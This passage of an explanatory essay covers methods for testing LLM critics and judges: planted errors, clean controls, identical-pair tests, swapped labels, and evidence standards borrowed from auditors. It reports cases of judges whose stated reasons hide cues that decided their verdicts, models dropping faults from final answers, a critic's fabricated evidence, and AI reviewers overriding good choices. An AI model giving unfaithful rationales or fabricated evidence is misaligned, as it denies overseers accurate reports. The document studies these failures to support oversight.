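Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 passed every stage of the process. The final set has 713 altered papers with one error each. People checked a sample of 59 errors from each model and accepted 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's as real.

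The models under test could return up to ten passages per paper, with the most serious first. A program compared these with the passages affected by the error:

Similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other ÷ words in the longer passage)

If the affected passage has 40 words and it takes 10 changes to turn the model's quote into that passage, the similarity is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a hit. The program also compares runs of sentences within a passage, so a model still gets credit if it quotes only part of it. If the wording doesn't match, an LLM judge can still count the error as found. A limit on the length of each quoted passage stops models from scoring a hit by quoting the whole paper. This scoring gave the same result as human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases on which the annotators agreed with each other.

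| Model | Error in its first passage | In its first three | In its first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model did best with ten passages partly because they typically returned nine, while the others returned four or five. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

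The filter also kept the scores low by removing errors that a strong model could find. It was imperfect. GPT-5 found 31% of its own errors in the final test, even though the researchers had kept only those it missed the first time. The final test accepted looser matches, which may explain some of this. Still, one failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't find a particular defect.

A hit shows that the model pointed to the right passage, but the model may have misunderstood the error. The scores also come only from altered papers, so a model that questions the main theorem of every paper would get credit whenever the planted error was in that theorem. Running the same model on the original paper would expose this, because a complaint it makes about both versions can't be a response to the planted error.

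Planted faults may also be much easier to find than ordinary ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared the two in code review. A program created 100 planted samples by inserting faults such as a missing null check or an off-by-one error into short code templates. The real samples were 50 bug fixes from projects such as React and Flask. The best of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted faults and 0.066 on the real ones.

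The drop probably exaggerates how badly the model handles real code. A program, rather than a person, labeled the real bugs. It treated every stretch of code that the developers had removed or changed as the location of a bug, but developers often tidy up other code while they fix one. If the models saw the fixes as the developers had submitted them, the new code no longer contained the bug. Kumar and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 other real code changes, for which people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make. Its F1 there was 0.364, far better than 0.066 but still less than half the score on planted faults.

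Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the length of the code changes. The model's F1 was 0.657 for changes under 10 lines and 0.043 for those over 150. But no planted change was longer than 40 lines, so all the longer ones came from the real set. The study therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of poor labels or harder bugs. Planting the same fault in a short change and a long one would isolate the effect of length.

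The company could edit one error message in the expense form so that it no longer names the field at fault. If the model reports this fault in the edited form, and didn't make the same complaint about the original, that complaint depends on the form. This would not show that the model can find kinds of faults nobody thought to plant, or that the other findings in its review are true.

### Clean controls

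A critic that reports every possible defect will report every planted one, so testers usually include systems without the defect and count how often the critic reports it anyway.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, tested whether models notice that a question they have been asked is itself faulty, for example because it contradicts the accompanying picture or refers to a picture that isn't there. The prompt didn't tell the models to look for faults. For seven models, the researchers also compared 639 faulty questions with the valid originals. These are the results for five of them:

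| Model | Faulty questions flagged | Valid questions flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 24.3 |

The largest Qwen model scores 19 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the faulty questions alone, but its lead falls to two points when each model's false-alarm rate is subtracted. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, about 26% of the Qwen model's flags would be correct, compared with 74% of Claude's.

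The original questions came from published test sets, but some contained ambiguities or contradictions, so Li and colleagues kept a question only if two validators considered it valid. Without this step, they would have counted some correct complaints as false alarms. The expense company has a similar problem, since it is unlikely to have a form without any faults. Its control form only needs to lack the particular defect being tested, such as an unhelpful error message.

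These rates may understate how often critiques raise false alarms, because the models were answering a question and had not been told to criticize it. Results from the code-review prompts that also requested a fix suggest that asking for faults can make a model find more of them.

Li and colleagues also compared five models' reasoning with their final responses. On average, 46% of the faults that a model identified in its reasoning were missing from its final response. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. A model that fails a planted-defect test may therefore have identified the defect and left it out. The model's reasoning, where available, is worth checking before anyone concludes that the model can't detect the defect.

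### Two copies of the same thing

For a critic that compares versions, two identical copies make an especially clean control. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical answers to a question and let them declare a tie. They call any preference between the copies "dark current", a term for the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness:

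Dark current = identical pairs for which the judge picks a winner ÷ all identical pairs

In the main test, two Qwen models judged 102 such pairs under a neutral and a strict instruction. Neither model ever picked a winner, which is compatible with a true rate of picking one of up to about 2.9%.

A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test too, so Usami and colleagues also checked, on the same tasks, whether each judge could pick the better of two different answers. Qwen2.5-32B did so 82% of the time under the neutral instruction but only 59% under the strict one, mainly because its ties rose from one to 67 in 204 comparisons. Under the neutral instruction, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picked the better answer 89% of the time, but it also preferred one of two identical answers in two of 102 pairs. Two cases are too few to show a serious problem, but the true rate could still be above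 the researchers' limit of 5%.

A model can do well overall and still do poorly on one kind of comparison. In a larger test with 485 tasks, another Qwen model met both of the researchers' standards. Under the strict instruction, it agreed with the reference labels in 80% of all comparisons but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. Unusual inputs, such as blank answers, can also cause errors. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical answers that contained text, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. A company whose review tool sometimes receives empty screenshots should therefore test that case separately.

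Usami and colleagues also tried pairs of short programs that were written differently but were equivalent. They ran both programs in each pair on every allowed input to confirm that the outputs matched. Three judges declared a tie for all 96 pairs under both instructions, and could still tell correct programs from faulty ones. The programs were simple, and real designs rarely come with such complete proof of equivalence.

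The company could label two identical copies of its expense form "current version" and "proposed version" and ask the model which is more demanding. If the model rates the proposed version as simpler, the company has little reason to trust the model's assessment of an actual redesign. Equal ratings are reassuring, but the model could still rate two different forms unequally because of a small difference that doesn't matter.

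### Changing the alleged cause

If a critique attributes a problem to a specific cause, removing that cause should make the criticism disappear. For example, a model's review might include the criticism that the form overwhelms people because it shows 28 fields on one page. That criticism should be absent from a review of a version that shows the same fields a few at a time, but it should remain if only the color of the header changes.

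The model should review each version in a separate session, without being told what has changed, and do so several times because its answers vary. Here are some possible results, as the number of reviews out of ten that contain the complaint:

| Original form | Fields split over pages | New header color | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | The complaint depends on how the form shows its fields |
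| 9 | 9 | 9 | The model says this about most forms, or something else in this form prompts it |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | The complaint is fragile, and almost any change removes it |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | The complaint depends on the header, whatever reason the model gives |

In the second case, the explanations can help. If the model still writes that all 28 fields are on one page, it is describing a form it hasn't been shown. If it now blames confusing labels, the original form may have had two problems, and the company could change the labels next.

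*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports a large test of this kind, with seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. It measures two things:

S = irrelevant changes after which the verdict stays the same ÷ all irrelevant changes

R = relevant changes after which the verdict changes ÷ all relevant changes

Neither S nor R means much on its own, because a judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

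The researchers asked each judge for a score and converted it into a verdict with a cutoff, which they set so that the verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the irrelevant changes. At that setting, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319. The judges therefore left their verdict unchanged for about two-thirds of the edits that should have altered it. The table shows some of the edits, illustrated with the claim "The new form may reduce mistakes by new employees":

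| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "…by all new employees" | 44.5% |
| Wider population | "…by employees" | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier | "…may greatly reduce…" | 23.5% |
| Removed hedge | "The new form reduces…" | 21.0% |
| Different word order (irrelevant) | "Mistakes by new employees may be reduced…" | 8.4% |
| Different formatting (irrelevant) | The same sentence as a bullet point | 2.9% |

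On average, the judges reacted more often to changes that made a claim cover more cases than to changes that made it more certain. A model used to check reports could therefore miss when a "may" has been dropped, and that omission can turn a cautious finding into an unsupported one.

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 9%. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do considerably better. The average R is also probably somewhat lower than the judges' ability to detect such edits, because a judge can detect a change and still give the same verdict if the scale is too coarse to express the difference.

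It is hard to make a change that is truly irrelevant. The researchers had a language model pad some sentences with filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make an extra claim. Three human annotators checked every edit, and by majority vote they judged that about two-thirds of the first 46 lengthened sentences claimed more than the originals. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, the annotators disagreed about the lengthened sentences so often that the researchers excluded those sentences from the study. A new header color could also be a relevant change if it makes the text on the form harder to read.

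When a complaint passes this test, the company knows that it depends on the feature, but not that the feature bothers anybody. A model that calls every form with more than 20 fields on a page overwhelming would pass perfectly. To find out whether employees are overwhelmed by those forms, the company needs tests with users, such as the falsification tests described earlier.

### Hidden cues

A critique can also depend on something that the model never mentions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influences by attaching false labels to texts. Six judges chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A label might state that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, or that one author was educated and the other wasn't. The researchers then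 swapped the labels without changing the texts.

They describe two measures:

Verdict shift rate = pairs for which the verdict changes when the labels are swapped ÷ all pairs

Cue acknowledgment rate = reasons that mention the label ÷ all reasons

The tables, however, report a different kind of verdict shift:

Net shift = share choosing the first text with labels in one order − share choosing it with the labels swapped

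The share of verdicts that change can be much larger than the net shift, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift. Suppose swapping the dates makes a judge follow the newer label in 20 of 100 pairs and the older label in 10. The verdict changes for 30% of pairs, but the net shift toward the newer label is only 10 points.

| Judge and texts | Labels | Net shift toward the first label | Reasons that mention the label |
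|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | Written by a human or a language model | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 points | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in its reasons, although the date evidently decided many of its verdicts. Anyone who read only the reasons would have thought it had compared the stories on their merits. In the last row, a label appeared in almost half of the reasons but hardly changed the verdicts overall. So a rationale can leave out something that influenced the verdict and mention something that didn't.

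Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to the author's gender, because those net shifts were between −6 and 4 points. The shifts show no consistent preference for either gender, but the labels could still have changed individual verdicts if changes in opposite directions canceled out.

Some of the shifts are also easier to defend than others. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge had no way of knowing that the label was false. Preferring a story because its author is educated is much harder to justify. There are also innocent explanations for why the rationales don't mention the labels. The judges had room for only a brief reason, and the required format made them give it after the verdict. All six models are now old. The problem isn't limited to judges. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which models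 followed hidden hints without acknowledging them in their step-by-step reasoning.

The company could run this test on its own reviewer by submitting the same screenshot of the expense form several times with a note that a well-known design agency made it, and several times with a note that an intern did. If the model finds more faults in the form when it's attributed to the intern, the company should remove information about who made a design before future reviews. If nothing changes, the company has ruled out one influence. The test can't detect the effect of a cue that nobody thinks to vary, such as the logo of a company with a reputation for poor software.

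### Acting on the critique

Another approach is to follow the critique and see whether the work improves. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, used it on questions with a known answer, mostly in mathematics. The model receives a question and somebody else's solution, writes a critique and then gives a corrected answer. Its score depends only on the corrected answer:

Score = questions with a correct answer after the critique ÷ all questions

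Earlier tests had instead checked whether the critic correctly judged the solution right or wrong. Tang and colleagues had people read critiques from one of these tests and found that about a third of those with the correct verdict were of low quality. A critic can correctly reject a solution by guessing, or by pointing to a mistake that isn't there.

About half of the supplied solutions were already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. The table also shows how often each model answered the same questions correctly without a solution to criticize:

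| Model | Solving the question alone | After critiquing a supplied solution |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 58.7% |

All six models beat 50%, but four of them did no better than when they worked alone. On one set of difficult science questions, half of the solutions given to Qwen2.5-72B were right but only 26.8% of its final answers were, so acting on its critiques there would have done more harm than good. The models are from 2024, and even o1-mini's gain is uncertain. Working alone, it got only 68% on an easy set of science questions where the others got 87% to 94%, possibly because the scoring program couldn't read some of its answers.

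The comparison with solving alone matters because a model can ignore the supplied solution, work out the answer from scratch and add a critique that had no effect on its answer. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this shortcut. A stricter test would give the critique to a second model and compare how often that model corrects the solution with and without the critique.

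For code, a program can check the correction. Jin and Chen propose a filter for cases in which a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on additional tests that stay within the written requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The rejection was unfounded, unless the tests miss the fault |
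| Passes | Fails | The rejection was unfounded, and the "fix" would have added a bug |
| Fails | Passes | The program had a real defect, and the fix removed it |
| Fails | Fails | The program has a defect, but the model hasn't shown that it understands it |

The first two outcomes expose false rejections that sound convincing. But a benchmark such as HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes the tests. The filter has access to those tests, so it can overturn a false rejection however poor the model's reasoning was. Its success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a company's own code, where the tests are usually incomplete. If the tests were complete, the company would have little need for the model's verdict.

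The proposed fix can still be useful without an answer key. An engineer could run both versions of the expense system on thousands of invented claims and look for claims they treat differently. For example, the original might reject a dinner that costs exactly €75 while the fixed version accepts it. Someone then only has to check whether the company's limit includes €75. If the two versions never differ, the alleged defect probably has no practical effect, or the invented claims don't include one that triggers it.

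A fix can help even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. A model that attributes a wrong total to a loop might rewrite the whole function and incidentally correct a rounding error elsewhere. The tests would then pass, which would seem to confirm that the loop was at fault. Similarly, if the company spreads the expense form's 28 fields over several pages and rewrites the labels at the same time, employees might make fewer mistakes only because they now understand the labels. They might also do better because they have filled in the form before.

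To test the diagnosis, the company should change only what the critique blames and compare the result with a version that has some other plausible fix. In the MANTEL experiments, for example, two fixes achieved the improvement on their own, but anyone who had tested only the version with all 29 fixes could easily have credited every one of them.

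## What evidence to require for each kind of finding

If the company accepted only findings that came with proof, nearly everything on its list would be true, but the list would probably omit most of the expense form's defects. Researchers can measure this trade-off in mathematics, where a program can supply the proof.

### What a strict requirement leaves out

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Language models now translate many theorems from ordinary language into Lean, and some translations are wrong. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool that helps people find these. It runs three automatic tests on each statement:

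1. It looks for a counterexample.
2. It checks whether the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 is true, but only because no such numbers exist.
3. It removes each assumption in turn, to see whether the theorem holds without it.

Che and colleagues ran the tests on 1,527 statements whose correct verdicts they already had, and also asked a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, to judge the statements. A strict reading of the tests counts only counterexamples and contradictions as faults, while a broad reading also counts unnecessary assumptions. The published figures imply these totals:

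| Method | Statements flagged | Flags that were right | Faulty statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, strict reading | 47 | 96% | 5% |
| Tests, broad reading | 85 | 88% | 8% |
| LLM judge | 906 | 87% | 87% |

Over the whole set, the judge found more than ten times as many faulty statements as the broad reading, with about the same precision. A company that accepted only formal evidence would have missed nearly all of them.

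But the judge's precision depended heavily on the material. On graduate-level mathematics, only 40 of its 78 flags were right, compared with seven of eight for the broad reading. The judge's precision was also higher because about 60% of all the statements were faulty. It wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound ones, so if only 5% of the statements had been faulty, about 19% of its flags would have been right.

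The strict reading may never have been wrong. Its two apparent errors concern statements that the answer key marks as faithful, but both statements are false when n is 0, a case the reference version excludes.

Most of the faults that the tests missed were in statements that were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. Finding these faults requires comparing the formal statement with the original text. The expense form could have the same kind of fault if its "Date" field stored the date of the claim but the accountants needed the date of the expense. The field would work without errors, so only someone who knew what the date was for would notice the problem.

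Che and colleagues also tried combining the two methods. Adding the test results to the judge's prompt didn't help (accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.0%), mainly because the judge already flagged most of the same statements. When they instead let a counterexample or contradiction overrule the judge, seven verdicts changed. Five improved, and the other two were the disputed cases. Strong evidence was therefore more useful for settling a disagreement than as a requirement for reporting a finding.

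### When a finding takes effect automatically

An evidence requirement that is too strict for a list of suspicions may be sensible for a reviewer that can change the system without approval. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two rules for such a reviewer. One AI agent chose from seven options, and a second agent reviewed the choice. In one set of tasks, the agents had to find the policy that suited everyone best without breaching a limit that protected one person's interests. In the other, they had to choose the public projects that gave the most benefit while staying within a budget and meeting a minimum level of coverage.

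Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly recorded that the original choice broke a binding rule and that the replacement didn't. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the reviewer's ability couldn't explain any difference. The table shows what broad authority did to choices that broke no rule, with 96 cases in each cell:

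| Tasks | Reviewer | Best choices made worse | Acceptable choices raised to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-8B | 85 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral Small 24B | 85 | 6 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | 57 | 49 |
| Projects | Mistral Small 24B | 39 | 84 |

The gate left all of these choices unchanged by design because they broke no rule, so it prevented both the damage and the improvements that changing them would have caused. When a choice did break a rule, the gate led to the best option as often as broad authority did, except in two project cases with Qwen.

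Which rule is better depends on how good the original choices are. Among choices that break no rule, the gate does better if the share that are already the best exceeds

improvements ÷ (improvements + damage)

For Mistral on the project tasks, that is 84 ÷ (84 + 39), or 68%. For Qwen on the policy tasks, it is 2.3%. The company has more to lose from a reviewer that can freely rewrite its form if the form is already good.

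The models were small and worked with tables in which a program could calculate the right answer, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would damage a real form. The same calculation would still work with the company's own figures.

Ali also tested whether a longer record would improve the reviews, by requiring the reviewer to report how far its recommended policy was from what people wanted overall, in addition to the evidence about the protected person. Out of 288 cases, Qwen's reviews led to the best option 17 times, down from 23, while Mistral's did so 34 times, up from 24. But Mistral's share of outcomes that respected the limit fell from 99% to 94%. Formatting may explain much of that fall, because the program couldn't read 38 of Mistral's longer responses, and an unreadable response left the original choice in force.

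A reviewer can record the evidence accurately and still make a bad decision. In a later test, the reviewers could keep the original option, replace it or ask for help. Both copied all the evidence correctly, but in all 48 cases where the original option was the best, Mistral replaced it with a worse one. Adding fields to a critique is therefore worthwhile mainly if a checker will use them to test the conclusion.

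### What auditors put in a finding

Government auditors have had to decide which fields those are. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets standards for audits of public programs. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, whose 2024 revision has applied to performance audits since December 15, 2025, names four elements of a finding. Here they are for an invented fault in the expense system:

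| Element | Meaning | Expense system |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What should be the case | Company rules limit dinners to €75 |
| Condition | What is the case | The form accepted a dinner for €90 |
| Cause | What explains the difference | The program checks the limit for hotels but not for meals |
| Effect | What results from the difference | The company refunds €15 more than its rules allow |

Auditors have to develop these elements only as far as the audit's purpose requires. If the purpose is to find out how a program currently operates, the condition alone may be enough. Likewise, a critic asked only what the form contains can report that it has 28 fields without showing that they bother anyone.

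By this standard, the claim that the form "overwhelms users" lacks both a feature to blame and a criterion for how demanding a form is allowed to be.

The standards also require auditors to relate the problems they found to the number of cases they examined, and to limit their conclusions if the results don't apply more widely. If the expense system overpaid three dinners, the company needs to know whether the critic looked at five claims or 5,000. Under a US regulation on audits of federal grants, eCFR's *Audit findings*, a finding should also indicate whether the sample was statistically valid. Where applicable, it should state whether the problem is isolated or systemic, whether the previous audit found it too, and what the responsible officials think.

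A finding that a program can check needs a more exact record. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that looks for errors in clinical trial tables. For each possible error, it reports what it checked, the observed value, the expected value and the location, with links to supporting material where available. If a table gives the share of patients with a side effect as 12 of 48, or 30%, the expected value is 25%, and any reader can repeat the division.

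In PROVE, a language model can work out what the labels in a table mean, but ordinary code does the arithmetic and decides whether a number is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested it on ten artificial sets of trial documents with planted errors. When they changed the wording of the labels, PROVE found 53% of the errors on average if it matched labels exactly, and 99%, without false alarms, if a language model matched them. Seven biostatisticians, who each reviewed one set for 15 minutes to an hour, found 47% on average, and about half of what they reported was wrong.

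The comparison favors PROVE, because its rules covered every type of error that was planted. It still shows a sensible way to divide the work. A language model could recognize that "Amount" on a receipt and "Total incl. tax" on the form refer to the same thing, and a program could then compare the two numbers.

Some information applies to the whole review and needn't be repeated in every finding. Chehbouni and colleagues propose documenting an LLM judge on five cards with 45 questions. Some questions cover the model's version, the full prompt, what the criteria miss and how often to retest the judge. Three others cover the harm that wrong results could do, how the judge's social impact compares with that of other methods, and the risks of acting on its results. The company could attach one set of cards to each review. Good answers would help a reader decide how far to trust the reviewer,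 but wouldn't establish that any particular finding is true.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

A single standard of evidence would be too demanding for some findings and too lax for others. A reader can confirm the number of fields from a screenshot, but no screenshot can confirm that employees find them exhausting. The table gives a minimum for each kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence to require | Support for the requirement |
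|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | The form shows 28 fields on one page | The version and the exact location | Argument |
| Omission | The form never explains project codes | A list of the pages and help texts searched | Mostly argument |
| Malfunction | The form loses a receipt after the back button | Starting conditions, steps, actual result, expected result and the reason to expect it | Experiments on code and mathematics |
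| Machine overload | The server is too slow at the end of the month | Requests per second, response times, failed requests and the agreed limits | Argument |
| Predicted human effect | New employees will find this form harder than a step-by-step version | A named group, task, comparison, measure and refuting result | Experiments on the problem, argument for the remedy |
| Measured human effect | New employees found this form harder | Their ratings or errors, the task, the number of people and the uncertainty | Argument, with some experiments |
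| Cause | Showing all the fields together makes the form harder | A comparison of versions that differ only in this respect | Argument, with some experiments |

The critic has to give a location because a reader can't check a feature without finding it. The reader still has to look, since the auditors of Fang and colleagues' reviewing agent found that about one in eight log entries misrepresented the paper. When the critic reports an omission, a list of its searches lets the reader see where it failed to look. Such a list would have exposed the complaints that comparisons were missing when they were in a paper's supplementary tables.

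The experimental support is strongest for malfunctions. Lean confirmed all 41 counterexamples that Che and colleagues' tests produced under the strict reading. In Jin and Chen's study, running a program and the proposed fix also exposed many of the false rejections. Somebody other than the critic has to follow the steps, because a critic's evidence can be fabricated, as the debugger output that curl received was.

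The row on machine overload needs little experimental support, because "too slow" means that a measured time exceeds a limit. For the language model that reads the receipts, the evidence would be how its accuracy changes as the text gets longer.

Cockton and Woolrych's analysts made false predictions, and a language model made errors in forecasting workload. These errors justify labeling claims about people as predictions, but they don't show that predictions become more accurate when the critic names a task and a comparison. The argument for requiring both is that without them, almost any result can appear to support the claim.

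Workload findings require measurements of people because of how workload is defined, and the size of the model's forecast errors is another reason to require them. In the MANTEL experiments, two of the 29 fixes produced the whole measured improvement, which shows how misleading a less careful comparison can be about causes.

### The expense-form finding, rewritten

The original critique said that the form "overwhelms users and imposes high cognitive load". A version that the company could test might look like this:

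| Part | Entry (all details and numbers are invented) |
|---|---|
| Feature | All 28 fields are visible before the employee picks a type of expense |
| Location | "New travel claim" page, version 4.2, screenshot 3 |
| People and task | Employees in their first three months file a claim with a hotel bill in yen, two taxi receipts and a dinner to divide between two projects |
| Comparison | A version with the same fields, labels and rules that shows four fields at a time on seven pages |
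| Prediction | The average raw NASA-TLX score will be at least 10 points higher with the one-page form |
| Test | 40 new employees file two similar claims, one with each version, and half of them start with the one-page form |
| Refuting result | The 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely below 10 points |
| Status | Feature: observed. Effect and cause: predicted |

A critique could state the finding this briefly: "The travel claim page shows all 28 fields at once. New employees will probably find a claim with several receipts more demanding here than on a version that shows four fields at a time. Nobody has tested this yet." This wording omits "overwhelms" because there is no agreed score above which a form counts as overwhelming.

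The refuting result uses an interval because an average from 40 people is uncertain. Suppose the difference between an employee's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points. The interval then extends this far on each side of the average:

2.02 × 20 ÷ √40 ≈ 6.4 points

Three possible results show what the company could conclude:

| Average difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
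| 2 points | −4.4 to 8.4 | The prediction is refuted |
| 8 points | 1.6 to 14.4 | The one-page form is more demanding, but the test can't show whether the difference reaches 10 points |
| 18 points | 11.6 to 24.4 | The prediction is confirmed |

In the second case, the company could test more people or decide that a smaller difference justifies a redesign. It is better to make that decision before the test, as with the choice of measure.

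The third result would also support the causal claim, if the two versions differ only in how many fields they show at once. It wouldn't show that experienced employees have the same difficulty, or that splitting the form over seven pages is the best solution.

Each status label needs a fixed meaning. "Observed" can mean that the critic saw the feature and gave its location, "predicted" can mean that nobody has seen the effect yet, and "confirmed" can mean that someone other than the critic has checked the claim. The entry should identify who checked the claim, so that readers don't mistake a model's confirmation of its own finding, as in the Mythos report on curl, for an independent check.

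Auditors make a similar distinction. The Montana Legislature's *Audit Reporting*, a guide for legislators, uses "potential effect" for harm that auditors consider possible but haven't observed. Che and colleagues' tool also has fixed wording for each type of result. If random testing finds a counterexample that Lean hasn't yet checked, the tool labels it a "candidate".

A finding's status can go out of date without the thing under review visibly changing. Che and colleagues attached 12,898 artificial review decisions to files from Lean's mathematics library, then compared 229 pairs of successive versions of those files. Their tool sent 118 decisions back for another look. For 78 of them, the theorem's text hadn't changed, but something it relied on had. Similarly, if the company raises its dinner limit from €75 to €90, a finding that the form wrongly accepts an €80 dinner becomes false even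 though the form hasn't changed. So the finding should record the versions of both the rules and the form.

### When to report a concern without evidence

Some concerns are serious enough to mention before anyone can demonstrate them. Under GAO's standards for examination engagements, one type of audit, auditors must include suspected fraud in their report if it is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to the subject of the audit. If it is less than material but still deserves the attention of those in charge, they report it to officials in writing. Below that level, they use their judgment. Even a suspicion must rest on sufficient evidence.

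The federal grant regulation also allows for estimates. For a major program, an auditor who finds $5,000 of doubtful spending under one type of requirement must report it if the likely total exceeds $25,000. A critic could follow the same principle and report one lost receipt if there is good reason to think many others are missing.

A reasonable minimum would be for a language model's critique to name the suspected harm, the part of the system involved, the reason for the suspicion and a check that could settle it. For the suspected loss of claims when two employees submit at once, the critique could point to the code that saves claims and suggest that an engineer compare the server's records with the stored claims. "The form seems stressful" gives the engineer nothing specific to check, though the company could ask about this in its next employee survey.

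GAO's *Requirements*, from the 2018 edition of the auditing standards, list several options for auditors when important evidence is weak. Auditors can look for independent confirmation, narrow the question so that they no longer need the evidence, or word the conclusion more cautiously and explain the weakness. They can also report the weakness itself as a finding. If the expense system keeps no record of failed submissions, for example, nobody can check whether claims disappear, and the company should probably fix the record-keeping first.

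Under the same requirements, a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for evidence that is irrelevant or unreliable. For example, fifty screenshots of the form can't show that a claim disappeared from the server. GAO's *Report Content* also tells auditors to explain significant limitations in the report, where the people who will act on it can see them.

### Severity and the cost of acting

GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* lists three factors for judging how significant a weakness in an organization's controls is: the size of its likely effect, the chance that the effect will occur, and the nature of the weakness, including how subjective the judgment is and whether fraud is involved. Auditors also consider weaknesses together. An unclear currency field and a missing confirmation page may each be minor, but together they could let an employee claim 20,000 euros for a 20,000-yen hotel bill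 without noticing.

Trębacz and colleagues' formula implies that more severe problems are worth reporting on weaker evidence, so a possible loss of money needs less evidence than an awkward label does. But if the proposed remedy is expensive, the company needs better evidence before it acts. GAO similarly asks for more and better evidence when the risk of a wrong conclusion is greater.

A simple calculation can help the company decide whether to test a finding before acting on it. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, C the cost of the change, T the cost of a test, and D the harm that a real defect would do while the company waits for the result. If the test is accurate and the change is worth making when the finding is true, testing first is better than acting immediately when

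(1 − p) × C > T + p × D

The left side is the expected waste from an unnecessary change, and the right side is the expected cost of testing and waiting. With invented figures, three findings about the expense form lead to different decisions:

| Finding | p | C | T | D | Expected waste | Cost of testing and waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 28 fields make the form too demanding | 50% | €20,000 | €3,000 | €500 | €10,000 | €3,250 | Test first |
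| A label is unclear | 50% | €50 | €3,000 | €0 | €25 | €3,000 | Change the label |
| Refunds may go to the wrong bank account | 10% | €500 | €1,000 | €20,000 | €450 | €3,000 | Hold refunds while investigating |

The last finding is the least likely to be true, but it justifies holding refunds for a few days, starting immediately, because the possible harm is large and the hold causes little disruption and can be reversed. Rewriting the payment system has a much higher C, so it would need stronger evidence.

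The probabilities should come from the company's own records where possible, such as the share of similar findings that turned out to be true. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute unless someone has compared it with past results. If the company can only guess p, it can try several values and see whether the decision changes. Testing the 28-field claim first is better for values of p up to about 83%.

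If a model reviewing the system can block or change it automatically, the company could limit this power to violations that a program can verify, such as a missing budget check. Ali suggests dividing findings this way and sending other improvements to a person or a more expensive review, but didn't test the idea. Under that rule, the model could stop a new version of the expense form that accepts dinners above the limit, but it couldn't split the form's 28 fields over seven pages just because it considered them overwhelming.

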